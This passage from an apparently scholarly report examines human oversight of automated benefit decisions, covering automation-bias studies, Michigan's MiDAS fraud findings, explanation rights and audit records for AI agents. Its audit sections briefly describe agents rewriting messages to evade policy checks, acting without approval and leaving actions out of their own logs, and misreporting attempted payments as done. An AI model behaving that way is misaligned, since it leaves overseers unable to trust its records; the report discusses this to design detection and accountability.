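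Their measure uses *entropy*, a quantity from information theory that expresses uncertainty in bits. If an outcome has possible values with probabilities *p*, its entropy *H* is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over those values. An outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0, and the toss of a fair coin has an entropy of 1. Let *Y* be the automation's output and *Z* the final outcome. The measure is

*H*(*Z* | *Y*) / *H*(*Z*)

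The measure is the share of the total uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the automation's output is known. It is 0 if the output always determines the outcome and 1 if the output gives no information about it.

Suppose a model flags 20 per cent of cases for suspension. The reviewer reverses one flag in ten and never suspends an unflagged claimant, so 18 per cent of all cases end in suspension. The total uncertainty is

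−0.18 log₂ 0.18 − 0.82 log₂ 0.82 ≈ 0.680

The outcome is certain for the 80 per cent of cases without a flag. The 20 per cent with a flag have a 0.9 chance of suspension and a 0.1 chance of reversal, which gives an entropy of about 0.469. The remaining uncertainty is therefore 0.2 × 0.469 ≈ 0.094, and the measure is 0.094 / 0.680 ≈ 0.14. If the reviewer approved every flag, the measure would be 0.

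This is more useful than the override rate of 2 per cent of all cases, because it compares the reviewer's influence with how much the outcomes vary. Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a simplified weapon system in which a machine classifies targets and a person makes the final decision. They found that the person's share is often low even when the person has major functions. They conclude that a policy of keeping a human in the loop can be misleading, because it does not show how much that human affects the outcome.

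The formula doesn't measure whether a reversal was right. Suppose the model flags 200 of 1,000 cases, and 20 of those flags are wrong.

| What the reviewer does with the 200 flags | Wrong flags reversed | Right flags reversed | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves all of them | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reverses the 20 wrong ones | 20 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Reverses 20 at random | about 2 | about 18 | 0.14 |
| Tosses a coin over each one | about 10 | about 90 | 0.43 |

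A reviewer who finds every wrong flag gets the same score as one who reverses flags at random, and a reviewer who decides by coin toss scores three times as high. The measure also falls to 0 for a reviewer who reverses every output, suspending all the unflagged claimants and none of the flagged ones, because the outcome is then perfectly predictable from the model's output.

Douer and Meyer's full formula takes into account everything the automation measured and calculated, not only its final label. Suppose a reviewer reverses exactly those flags whose score is below 0.7. Someone who knew the scores could predict every outcome, so the measure would be 0 even though the reviewer had reversed some flags. This is sensible because a program could have applied the same cut-off.

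The calculation also assumes that the people, the model and the mix of cases stay stable over time, and it needs enough cases to estimate the probabilities. An agency that retrains its model every month may never have a long enough stable period. The measure is most useful as a warning when it is near 0. A low value can mean that the reviewer approves everything or that the model seldom needs correcting, and only a catch rate can distinguish the two. In either case, the agency should not tell the public that its officers determine the outcome.

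### What changed reviewers' behaviour

In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and told them immediately whether they had been right. These participants still accepted more than half of the chatbot's wrong answers, but they rejected 42.3 per cent, compared with 20.0 per cent in the group without these rewards. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, so they had become more discerning and not just more suspicious.

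The payments were small, but the feedback would be hard to reproduce in an office. A puzzle has a known answer, but a benefits agency may learn only months later, or never, that a deposit was a loan. Planted errors could supply some of this feedback, because the agency knows the answer and can tell the officer straight away. The experiment did not separate the effects of payment and feedback, so it is unclear whether feedback alone would be enough.

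In the second experiment, a 30-second limit reduced accuracy on puzzles without the chatbot from 46.9 to 32.6 per cent. It did not make participants follow wrong advice more often, as they did so 72.3 per cent of the time under the limit and 74.6 per cent without it. But across all three experiments, people who rejected a wrong answer were less likely to find the right one under time pressure. Longer reviews may therefore help officers find the right answer after they reject a wrong one, without making them reject wrong answers more often.

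Warnings attached to individual recommendations have shown some promise. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors trained to use AI worked on six cases, three of which came with deliberately wrong advice from ChatGPT. One group saw only the advice, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three models from different families. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (uncertainty range 1.4 to 13.9). If the wrong advice lowered scores about as much as in the earlier Pakistani trial, the warnings offset roughly half of that loss, but the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT.

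The traffic light requires three extra models to assess every recommendation, which costs little compared with paying for a doctor's time. Its weakness is that the doctor may defer to the light. If the models all miss the same error, the light will be green for a wrong diagnosis, and the doctor will have both the recommendation and the green light as reasons to believe it.

Studies of explanations have found mixed results. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Those who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. Seeing only a diagnosis, or seeing a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, produced smaller gains that could have been due to chance.

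Spitzer and colleagues' figures give little support to their argument that the reasoning helped radiologists find the model's errors. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the step-by-step version 30.4 per cent of the time and the bare diagnosis 30.6 per cent. Part of the gain may have come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80 per cent of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75 per cent when it gave only a diagnosis. The list did the most harm, because radiologists followed its first entry 80 per cent of the time when the diagnosis and explanation were both wrong. They may have done so because a list of alternatives looks as if someone has already considered them. With only 20 cases, these comparisons depend on a few wrong diagnoses.

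Longer explanations also take time to read. The step-by-step version averaged 189 words and the bare diagnosis 63. At 240 words a minute, the difference adds about half a minute to each case, which is most of the 40 seconds the benefits officer spent.

Anthropic stopped asking users to approve most commands. An automated check now allows commands it judges safe and blocks those it judges risky, and it goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row. This frees a lot of attention that users could give to the agent's plans, which they already reject fairly often. The check still missed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands in the test, and Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. An agency that copied this approach would also have to stop saying that a person decided the routine cases.

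Making people answer for their decisions may also help. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research in which it reduced automation bias. But it matters which decisions people have to justify. Allegheny County required a supervisor's approval only for rejecting a mandatory label, which made agreement the easier choice. The benefits agency could ask officers to defend a sample of their approvals as well.

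Reviewers can also lose the skill that makes their disagreement valuable. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column republished in The Straits Times, points out that airlines deal with this by encouraging pilots to fly by hand from time to time. Benefits officers could likewise decide some cases without seeing a score or recommendation. If the agency did this for 5 per cent of 10,000 cases a month, at 20 minutes each, it would need about 167 hours of staff time a month. It would also learn how its officers decide without the model.

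## Consequences, appeals and correction

An officer who refuses a wrong suspension protects the claimant only if the payment system acts on the refusal. A tribunal's order to restart a benefit may wait in a queue while the claimant's rent falls due. A program may carry out one instruction several times, as Horizon did when it recorded a single £8,000 transfer four times. The effect may also come before any person has made a decision, as when Uber's software suspended drivers. A forum therefore needs evidence of the effect itself from the bank, the employer or the person concerned, because the agency's file on the decision cannot provide it.

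### From a proposed action to a confirmed one

When an AI agent acts through other people's systems, the action passes through four states. Suppose the benefits agency's agent is arranging a back payment of 600 to a claimant.

- *Proposed*: the agent has asked to make the payment.
- *Authorised*: an officer or a rule has allowed this amount to go to this account.
- *Attempted*: the agent's software has sent the instruction to the bank.
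- *Confirmed*: the bank reports that the money has reached the account.

An agent that writes "I have paid the claimant" may only have attempted the payment. If the bank's reply goes missing, the agent cannot tell whether the payment went through. If it tries again, the claimant may receive 1,200 instead of 600, and the agency may later pursue her for the excess. If it gives up, she may receive nothing. The usual remedy is to give each authorised payment a unique number and have the bank ignore any second instruction with the same number, so that the agent can safely retry. If the bank can't do this, the agent should report the outcome as unknown, and someone should check the account before sending more money.

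The confirmation has to show that the instruction took effect. A bank may reply "accepted" when it has only received the instruction, then reject the payment an hour later because the account has closed.

An authorisation can also go out of date. An officer could approve a suspension on Monday, the claimant's letter about the loan arrive on Wednesday, and the payment system stop her money on Friday. The system should check the file again just before it acts, and return the case to the officer if anything relevant has changed.

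### Where the approval belongs

Irreversible actions need explicit authorisation, as Tallam proposes. It must come before the attempt, because an appeal cannot undo the action, even if it finds that the action was wrong. An officer can check an action afterwards if undoing it would fully restore the person's position.

Many effects of a decision become harder to reverse over time. An agency that stops a benefit on the 1st and restarts it on the 3rd may do little harm, but by the 10th the claimant may have missed a rent payment. The deadline for review should therefore depend on when the harm becomes lasting, regardless of the agency's backlog.

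A process with several effects may need several approvals. An agency can withdraw a fraud finding more easily than it can make up for months of missing wages, so approval of the finding should not also count as approval to seize money. The second approver would check different things, such as whether the notice arrived and whether an appeal is pending. Michigan's unemployment agency had no second approval. Adding one takes staff time and delays the recovery of real debts.

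### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

The agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, the program looked for discrepancies between employers' wage reports and claimants' statements, then sent the claimant a questionnaire. Anyone who failed to answer within 10 days online, or 14 days by post, received a finding of intentional fraud. Some multiple-choice answers also produced that finding, even if the person had indicated that the mistake was unintentional, and MiDAS could not assess intent.

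Some discrepancies came from averaging, as in Robodebt. In its notice, the agency told Khadija Cole that she had earned exactly $733.45 every week from early April to late June 2014.

A fraud finding ended any current benefits and added a penalty of up to four times the overpayment. Patti Jo Cahoo's bill was $7,095 for benefits and $28,380 in penalties. If a claimant did not appeal within 30 days, MiDAS sent a demand for payment and then intercepted tax refunds. If the refunds did not cover the debt, the agency took money from the person's wages.

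The agency sent Kristen Mendyk's notices to an address she had left. She was supposed to keep her address current, but several of the agency's letters came back as undeliverable. She says she learned of the findings only in 2017, when she tried to file another claim. By then the agency had collected $5,983.71 from her.

The forms carried the agency director's name under the words "authorized by", as the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan noted in a later opinion in the same case. Debra Singleton, who led the unit that collected overpayments, had no power to stop collection. When people called her staff to question a finding, the staff told them to hang up and call customer service.

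The agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015, and Michigan later banned findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer. The error rate that most accounts quote is 93 per cent. It comes from an early review of about 22,000 cases that the computer alone had decided, as the Associated Press (2017) reported. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final results for people who had not appealed:

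| How the agency made the finding | Cases | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All cases | 62,784 | about 70% |

These figures imply about 44,000 reversals. In most of them, the fraud label was wrong because the person had been overpaid but had not intended fraud. In an interim count of cases with some staff involvement, however, 72 per cent of reversals involved averaged quarterly wages, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). In those reversals, the earnings figures themselves were often unreliable.

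The cases referred to investigators may have been stronger, so their lower reversal rate does not prove that investigators caught the computer's mistakes. Staff could also follow the same decision rules as MiDAS when making findings, and those rules required a fraud finding when someone did not reply.

Appeals had resolved only 4,955 other cases, about 7 per cent of the total. Most of the wrong findings would have stood if the agency had relied on appeals.

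### When the loss happened

The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) recounts that the agency told Grant Bauserman in December 2014 that he owed $19,910. He protested in time, but the agency took his tax refund in June 2015. That September it declared its findings "null and void", and it later returned the money. His right to appeal had not protected him because the agency collected the money before resolving the matter.

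Bauserman had by then sued on behalf of others in the same position. The state argued that the claim was too late, but in 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court held that Bauserman's claim was timely because the harm occurred when the agency took the money, not when it issued the finding. In July 2022 the court ruled that the plaintiffs could seek damages for a breach of the state constitution. The state later announced a $20 million settlement, explaining that the six-month time limit excluded everyone from whom the agency had first collected before 9 March 2015 (State of Michigan, 2022).

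Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, reports that in January 2024 a judge approved the settlement for about 3,000 people. The state had separately set out to refund more than $20.8 million after its review. Refunds could not undo all the harm from the findings. Carr describes foreclosures, bankruptcies and people still failing credit checks years later.

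In the federal case, the delay between the findings and the claimants' losses helped the officials. The appeal judgment in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, published by FindLaw, concerned four claimants whose benefits had ended before the agency accused them. They lost money months or years after the findings, and the agency had sent notices and offered appeals in between. The judges held that no earlier case had clearly established that such a procedure was unlawful, so two supervisors were immune from the claim. The judges did not decide whether the notices were constitutionally adequate. The claimants settled with the contractors that had worked on MiDAS for $180,000, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*.

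The agency faced a similar complaint about collection during the pandemic. Its software could not distinguish finished overpayment cases from those still under appeal, according to the Michigan League for Public Policy. In May 2025, a judge approved a $55 million settlement that affects more than 23,000 workers (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Michiganders benefit from UIA reforms inspired by pandemic era lawsuit*, 2025). The settlement bars collection until a person has exhausted any right to review or appeal (MIRS, *Preliminary OK given to $55M settlement in UIA collection case*).

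### Challenging the right layer

The Michigan claimants needed different information depending on what had gone wrong. Cole needed to see that her weekly earnings figure was an average, so she could respond with payslips. Mendyk admitted reporting a wrong amount but denied meaning to mislead anyone, so payslips would not have cleared her. She needed to know why the agency had inferred intent, which its notices did not explain.

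Someone who objects to the rule that silence proves fraud needs a copy of the rule and access to a person or court that can set it aside. An examiner who only checks whether the questionnaire came back will confirm the finding every time. If an officer instead made a wrong judgement, for example by suspending the benefit despite knowing that the deposit might be a loan, the claimant needs the officer's reasons and a reviewer who can make a fresh decision.

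Few people can tell from a letter whether to challenge the facts, the label, the rule or the officer's reasons. The agency should state each of these separately, accept a single appeal against any of them, and send the appeal to the right person itself.

### Rights to an explanation

European law gives people part of this information. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a phone company had refused a customer known as CK a 10-euro contract for poor credit. The credit assessor told her that it had given certain data about her equal weight, yet the score it disclosed suggested very good credit.

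The assessor owed her an explanation of the result actually used against her. Such an explanation is mainly meant to let a person express a view on an automated decision and contest it, and a detailed account of every step would not be concise or intelligible enough for that. One acceptable method might be to tell people how much different data would have changed the result.

The choice of comparison affects how easily a claimant can correct a mistake. The benefits agency could truthfully tell its claimant that a deposit of 1,900 would not have led to suspension, but she would learn only about the threshold, not the mistake. If the agency told her that a deposit recorded as a loan repayment would not have counted, she would know what evidence to send.

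The judges treated the right to check one's data as separate from the right to an explanation. A claimant therefore has reason to ask for both, since a clear account of the method may not reveal an error in her data. Getting a remedy may also take years. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that CK's rights had been infringed, but the enforcement authority refused to act, and this ruling came more than five years after that finding.

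If an officer made the final decision, the claimant may have to rely on the EU's AI Act instead. *Article 86*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, lets a person ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must be based on the system's output and have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right, and it does not itself require the deployer to correct anything.

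The European consumer organisation BEUC wants official guidelines to connect explanations to a remedy. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) proposes that deployers provide explanations without being asked, with enough information for a person to recognise a breach of the Act and complain to a regulator.

It is unclear how far people can use Article 86 before December 2027. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, but it depends on the definition of a high-risk system, which is in the postponed sections.

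### After the agency learns about the loan

Suppose the claimant in the invented case appeals, and her friend confirms that the 2,400 was a loan repayment. The bank's entry was right and should stay as it is. The agency has to change what it built on that entry:

- **The payment.** The agency restarts the benefit, pays the arrears and checks that the money has arrived. It also considers compensation for costs such as late-rent charges.
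- **The label.** "Undeclared income" becomes "loan repayment, reported by the claimant and her friend". The old label stays in the file, marked as withdrawn, because deleting it would hide why her money stopped.
- **The policy result.** The engine applies the rule again. Under version 7 it now returns "not applicable", and the agency cancels any other action that relied on the earlier permit.
- **The training data.** The case no longer counts as an example of fraud.
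- **Copies elsewhere.** Every body that received the flag receives the correction.

Correcting the training data does not change the model already in use. If the friend repays a second instalment next month, the model may flag her again. Until the agency retrains the model, it needs a way to prevent another suspension for the same reason.

Appeals also correct only part of the training data. If one in ten of the 490 honest people flagged in the earlier example appealed successfully, 441 would remain in the files as apparent frauds. The agency should train only on outcomes that someone has investigated. It should also look for other deposits that might be loan repayments, without waiting for the claimants affected to appeal.

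The GDPR requires an organisation that corrects personal data to tell each recipient, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. An agency can do this only if it has kept a list of recipients. If a housing office refused the claimant a tenancy because of the flag it received, it has to reopen that decision as well as amend its file.

A correction can fail to reach even another part of the same agency. On 4 January 2017, Michigan's agency cited Cahoo's alleged fraud to oppose the cancellation of her debt in bankruptcy. About a month later, it issued a new determination in her fraud case. The unit that prepared the agency's bankruptcy files had no procedure for checking whether a fraud finding was valid.

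## Records that keep the layers apart

When the claimant appeals, the agency has to explain a suspension that it ordered weeks or months earlier. Courts that review government decisions generally want the grounds on which the officer acted, not the best defence that staff can now construct from the file. The agency therefore has to record those grounds when it decides. It also has to keep a separate entry for each layer, because a single statement of reasons will not show whether the model, the rule or the officer was at fault.

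### Reasons given at the time

The US Supreme Court stated this principle clearly in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). In September 2017 the acting Secretary of Homeland Security, Elaine Duke, ended DACA, a programme that gave about 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children protection from deportation and permission to work. Her only stated reason was that the programme was unlawful. A trial judge found this explanation too thin and invited the department to expand it. Nine months after the original decision, Duke's successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, wrote a second memorandum that added several policy reasons.

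The justices refused to consider the new reasons. Everyone agreed that the department had the power to end DACA, so the dispute was mainly about how it had done so. An agency that has given an inadequate explanation may elaborate on its original reasons, or it may make a new decision for new reasons, following the procedure for a new decision. It may not defend the old decision with new reasons, which the justices called "post hoc rationalization". Duke's original memorandum also failed, because the legal objection concerned the programme's work permits and other benefits, and Duke gave no reason for ending the protection from deportation as well.

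People who write reasons after a challenge already know the other side's arguments and can choose grounds to meet them. Brandes adds two justifications from the same ruling, that the rule makes agencies more accountable and that it spares litigants from having to respond to changing reasons. Suppose the benefits agency learned about the loan and then defended the suspension by saying that the claimant had been abroad. The officer did not approve the original suspension for that reason, even if it is true and might justify a new one.

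AI makes it very easy to produce reasons after the fact. Anyone can reopen the case a year later and ask the model why it recommended suspension, and it will generate a fluent answer. Even an explanation generated alongside an answer can omit what influenced that answer. One generated a year later, perhaps after an update, is even weaker evidence of what led to the recommendation.

Legal systems differ in how much explanation they require. EU law imposes a general duty to state reasons. In Australia, when an Act requires written reasons, the decision-maker must set out the findings on material facts and refer to the evidence for them. English law has no general duty to give reasons, as Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) point out in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*. These duties mostly bind public bodies, so a private lender may have to explain less. The Court of Justice of the European Union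 treats inadequate reasons as a separate defect from an unlawful decision. An institution can therefore lose a case over its reasons even if its decision was defensible.

### From a reviewable process to a record of one decision

English judges usually examine how an official reached a decision rather than its merits. They ask whether the official considered everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, got the facts right, avoided the appearance of bias and did not hand the decision to someone else. Cobbe and colleagues based their *reviewability* framework for automated decisions on this approach. Under this framework, an organisation should keep records at four stages: commissioning the system, building the model, making decisions and investigating them afterwards.

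For the benefits agency, the commissioning records would include the vendor contract and the reasons for wanting a fraud model. The model-building records would cover the choice of training cases. Someone who looks only at the day of the suspension will miss these earlier choices, and Cobbe and colleagues suspect that many organisations fail to record them because nobody realises they will matter.

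They recommend selective records, which should be accurate, proportionate, and both relevant and comprehensible to the forum that will use them. Disclosing everything can make the important document hard to find, but keeping too little can mislead investigators. For example, if the agency logs every model score but not the list of actions it gave the agent, an investigator will probably blame the model for a designer's mistake.

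In 2019, Singh, Cobbe and Norval introduced *decision provenance*, which means tracing data through connected systems. Like the W3C's PROV histories, it helps an investigator follow a flag from the agency to the housing office that relied on it.

Reviewability identifies the stages that need records but leaves the format open. Brandes proposes a test for the record of a single decision. A reader who has only the record and the items it cites should be able to explain the resulting status, know how far to rely on it, repeat the decision where possible and challenge it. To make that possible, the record has to answer ten questions:

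1. What did someone assert, and who asserted it?
2. Why was the matter not already settled?
3. What material did the decider consider?
4. Who or what decided?
5. Which rule applied, and how?
6. What status resulted, and where and for how long does it hold?
7. What does the status not establish?
8. What must stay true for the status to hold?
9. Can someone repeat the decision, and which parts can nobody repeat?
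10. Where, and on what grounds, can someone challenge it?

Brandes defends each question by asking what a reader could no longer do if it were removed. Without an answer to the eighth question, for example, nobody could tell that the claimant's suspension should end once the deposit turns out not to be income.

A record can answer all ten questions and still be useless or false. Brandes therefore separates four properties:

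| Property | Meaning for the suspension record | What can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Conformance | Every required field has an entry, and the entries are consistent | Software |
| Adequacy | The entries are specific enough to explain and challenge this suspension | A reader |
| Fidelity | The entries are true; for example, the officer really saw the listed documents | Evidence from outside the record |
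| Merits | The suspension was right | Argument about the facts, the rule and the alternatives |

A record is *sufficient*, in his terms, if it is adequate and true, even if the decision it describes was bad. A truthful and specific record of a bad suspension allows a tribunal to find the mistake.

A record can conform to a template without being complete or accurate. Brandes tested a template he had written earlier and found that its basic validation accepted a record with all 19 answer fields empty. He then added three stricter checks, which caught the empty record. But when he changed a split vote to a unanimous one, the false record passed every check. Five examples that came with the template also passed, although they all used the same boilerplate for how to challenge a decision.

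### What 25 platforms wrote

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give reasons when they remove content or restrict an account, and to send a version of those reasons to a public database. Brandes compared the database's template with his ten questions. The template has no field for why the matter was unsettled, what the restriction depends on, whether anyone can repeat the decision, or how to challenge it. The last gap matters less because the platform's notice to the user must explain the routes for redress.

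Brandes then drew one real statement from each of 25 platforms. All 25 identified who had decided and what the restriction was. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule, although the template has a field for this. On a stricter reading, 24 lacked this explanation. One platform had entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in the compulsory field for the facts. Another admitted that its staff did not know when the content was created and had entered the decision date so that the upload would work.

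The sample is only 25 statements from a database of more than 4.7 billion, and 23 of them came from a single day. A language model graded the statements and Brandes checked its grades, but no independent person graded them. He also wrote the questions with his own template in mind, and he has not tested whether people find more mistakes when they have such a record. Chaturvedi and colleagues report the same weakness in most of the 122 studies they reviewed, which argue for accountability mechanisms without measuring them. Still, the 25 statements are enough to show that a compulsory field does not reliably produce an answer.

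### Recording what an agent did

AI agents need some additional records because one instruction can lead to dozens of actions. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, set out five things an auditor needs:

- *Action recoverability*: the log includes every action that matters, with enough detail to reconstruct it. An entry for a database search is of little use without the search terms.
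- *Lifecycle coverage*: the log includes retries, refusals and approvals. Suppose a policy check blocks an agent's email, and the agent rewrites it and then gets a person's approval. If only the final email appears in the log, the auditor cannot tell whether the agent was evading the check.
- *Policy checkability*: the log contains the fields that the rules refer to.
- *Responsibility attribution*: an auditor can follow the chain from the person who set the task to the program that acted.
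- *Evidence integrity*: nobody can alter the log unnoticed.

If a field that a rule needs is missing from every log entry that could have supplied it, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent complied, however many other events the log records. For example, the agency's rule requires an officer's approval before a payment stops. If the logged approvals have no times, the auditor cannot tell whether they came before or after the payments stopped. The agency should therefore list the fields each rule needs before it designs its logs.

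Nian and colleagues also measured how much such logging slows an agent. Their program Aegis intercepts each action, checks it against policy and writes a protected record. Over 1,000 consecutive actions, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99 per cent of delays were under about 23 milliseconds. A language model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond, so users would not notice the delay. Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly stopped 1.2 per cent of 500 harmless actions.

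They measured the delay on their own tool and have not carried out a complete audit of a working system. Aegis recorded which program acted but not the full chain of delegation behind it. The method also covers only rules that a machine can check, such as "get approval first", and not rules like "disclose nothing that could identify the customer".

### One suspension, six entries

In the invented benefits case, a full record might look like the one below. The person or system that performs a step normally writes the entry for that step, except that software outside the agent's control records what the agent did, and the case-screen software records what the officer saw. Each writer closes an entry before the next step begins, and later corrections go in as new entries.

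```
CASE 4471: SUSPENSION OF BENEFIT

1. RECORDED FACT
   Writer:   bank-data service, 3 March, 09:02
   Entry:    The bank reports a deposit of 2,400 on 27 February.
   Limits:   The bank gives no reason for the payment.

2. CLASSIFICATION
   Writer:   scoring service, model 3.2, 09:03
   Entry:    Score for undeclared income: 0.81.
             Threshold: 0.70 (head of fraud policy, 12 January).
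   Limits:   About 19 in 100 cases with this score are false alarms.

3. RECOMMENDATION
   Writer:   tool log, outside the agent's control, 09:05
   Entry:    The agent proposed suspension.
   Options:  suspend; close the case (service design team).
   Searches: bank data, complete;
             correspondence, failed (folder missing).
   Limits:   Nobody has asked the claimant about the deposit.

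4. POLICY DETERMINATION
   Writer:   policy engine, suspension policy version 7, 09:06
   Inputs:   undeclared_income = 2,400 (inferred by the model)
             in_hospital = no (reported by the hospital register)
   Entry:    Permit, with an officer's approval before payment stops.
   Limits:   The rule permits suspension but does not require it.

5. HUMAN DECISION
   Writer:   case-screen software, 11:20:10 to 11:20:50
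   On screen: the agent's two-sentence report, the score,
             the policy result
   Unread:   bank entry, claimant's correspondence
   Time:     40 seconds
   Options:  approve (one click);
             refuse (written reasons and a call to a supervisor);
             write to the claimant (not available on this screen)

   Writer:   officer 112, 11:20:50
   Entry:    Approved.
   Reason:   "Over the limit."

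6. CONSEQUENCE
   Writer:   payment system, 6 March, 00:10
   Entry:    The system withheld a payment of 610.
   Confirmed: the bank reports no benefit payment on 6 March.
   Ends if:  the deposit turns out not to be income.
   Repeat:   entries 2 and 4 from stored inputs; not entry 5.
   Appeal:   appeals unit, against any entry above
```

Many agencies would keep something closer to this:

```
3 March 11:20:50  SUSPEND 4471  approved by officer 112
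```

The log line is true, and it would satisfy an auditor who asked only whether every suspension had an approval. In *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, Solozobov (2026) calls this kind of record compliance evidence because it shows that someone followed a procedure. Governance evidence lets a reader reconstruct the decision and judge whether the process was adequate for the risk.

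With the full record, a tribunal could find at least four faults. The service design team gave the agent no option to write to the claimant. The agent could not open her correspondence, and nobody followed that up. Version 7 let the policy engine treat a model's inference as an established amount. The officer wrote "Over the limit", repeating the error in the agent's report. From the log line alone, the tribunal could identify only the officer.

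The officer and the software both contribute to the record of the human decision because people do not reliably remember what they paid attention to. An officer may sincerely remember reading a file that nobody opened. The software cannot record attention either, but it can show which documents were never opened.

The agency also needs a list of the official responsible for each service and engine, so that a tribunal has someone to question. The list must keep past entries, because if the head of fraud policy leaves in June, the tribunal will still need to know who set the threshold in January.

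### Hashes, chains and signatures

A record made at the time loses much of its value if someone can rewrite it without being noticed. The usual protection starts with a *hash*, a short string that a standard formula calculates from a file. Anyone with the file can recalculate the hash, and changing a single character of the file produces a different one.

A *hash chain* links the entries of a log. If *H* is the formula, the hash of entry *i* is

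*h*ᵢ = *H*(entryᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁)

Each hash therefore depends on everything before it. If someone changes the agent's recommendation in entry 3, that entry's hash changes and no longer fits the one in entry 4. A person who controls the whole log can get around this by recalculating every later hash. The agency can guard against that by regularly sending the latest hash to an outside body, such as its auditor, because a rewritten chain will not match the auditor's copy.

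A *digital signature* adds evidence of origin. The signer uses a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the secret key's holder signed this exact text. Nian and colleagues rank logs in four levels: unprotected, append-only (nobody can delete or reorder entries), hash-chained and signed.

These tools establish less than their names suggest, and Brömme (2026) sets out the limits of each in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*. A hash can show that an entry has not changed, but not that it was ever true. A signature can show which key signed, but not that its owner was honest or understood the text. Officer 112's signature on "Over the limit", for example, would be valid. A recorded approval can show that someone approved under a certain policy, but not that the approval was wise or legally sufficient.

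### What a flawless log cannot prove

Events that nobody recorded are the hardest to detect. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites a test in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and false entries into agents' logs. A hash chain maintained by the agents' own software detected none of them, while a log kept outside that software detected all 28.

Better cryptography would not have helped, because valid signatures do not show whether a log is complete. Suppose the agency's log for March lists 400 suspensions, each with an approval. Those may have been all the suspensions, or the agent may also have suspended a 401st claimant without approval and left her out of the log. The log would be identical in both cases, and its signatures would be valid. Anyone who reads only the log therefore cannot tell whether every suspension had an approval.

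An agency that claims "an officer approves every suspension" therefore has to make the claim checkable. Zhao requires the agency to fix four things before anyone looks at the evidence: the policy and its version, the actions and dates covered, the records that would settle the claim and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. For example, the agency could claim that for every suspension in March, an officer gave approval, naming the claimant and the amount, before the payment stopped. The approval system would write one record and the bank another. The verdict would be *supported*, *contradicted* or *undecidable*.

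In Zhao's constructed example, a firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent's chat window shows that a user confirmed one message, but the separate server that issues permissions has a complete log and issued none for that message. The firm's policy requires a permission from the server, so this one email contradicts the claim. For another email, the firm has lost an hour of the server's log. Zhao treats that email as undecidable, because a missing record of permission does not prove that nobody gave permission.

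Disproving such a claim is much easier than proving it. A single suspension without an approval disproves it if the approval log is complete. Proving it takes an independent record of every suspension, from a system that the agent cannot bypass. Zhao proves these conditions mathematically but has not tested the method on a working agent. Even a supported claim would not show what the officers understood when they approved the suspensions.

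An agency can roughly measure the gaps in its records with a ratio Brömme proposes, the number of expected events that have a valid record divided by the number of expected events. If the bank reports that 400 benefit payments stopped in March and the agency can match 388 of them to approvals, coverage is 388 / 400, or 97 per cent. The expected number has to come from outside the log, because if the agency counted only the suspensions in its own approval log, coverage would be 388 / 388 and the 12 missing cases would not be counted.

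### How staff respond to record-keeping

Record-keeping also changes how people work. In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 people who manage, build or use algorithmic systems. Fifty-eight said that keeping records had changed their organisation, and 50 of those 58 considered the changes positive. Some said their colleagues had become more careful and thorough.

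But 23 respondents said that employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One described people making "mass changes" to data to meet performance targets and reversing them after the audit. In the survey, Chappidi and colleagues list falsification among the things employees may do, but they do not count how often it happened. Brandes goes further, citing the survey as evidence that some respondents reported falsified records. The respondents came from an online recruitment platform, so the 23 per cent does not show how common evasion is elsewhere.

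A hash chain with outside copies would have exposed the mass changes, because both the alteration and its reversal would have left traces. It would not stop people from choosing flattering words when they first write an entry. If the agency ranks officers by time on screen, some will leave files open without reading them. The agency can reduce the temptation by using these times to find overloaded teams rather than to discipline individuals, and by checking a sample of entries against the bank's data and the telephone log.

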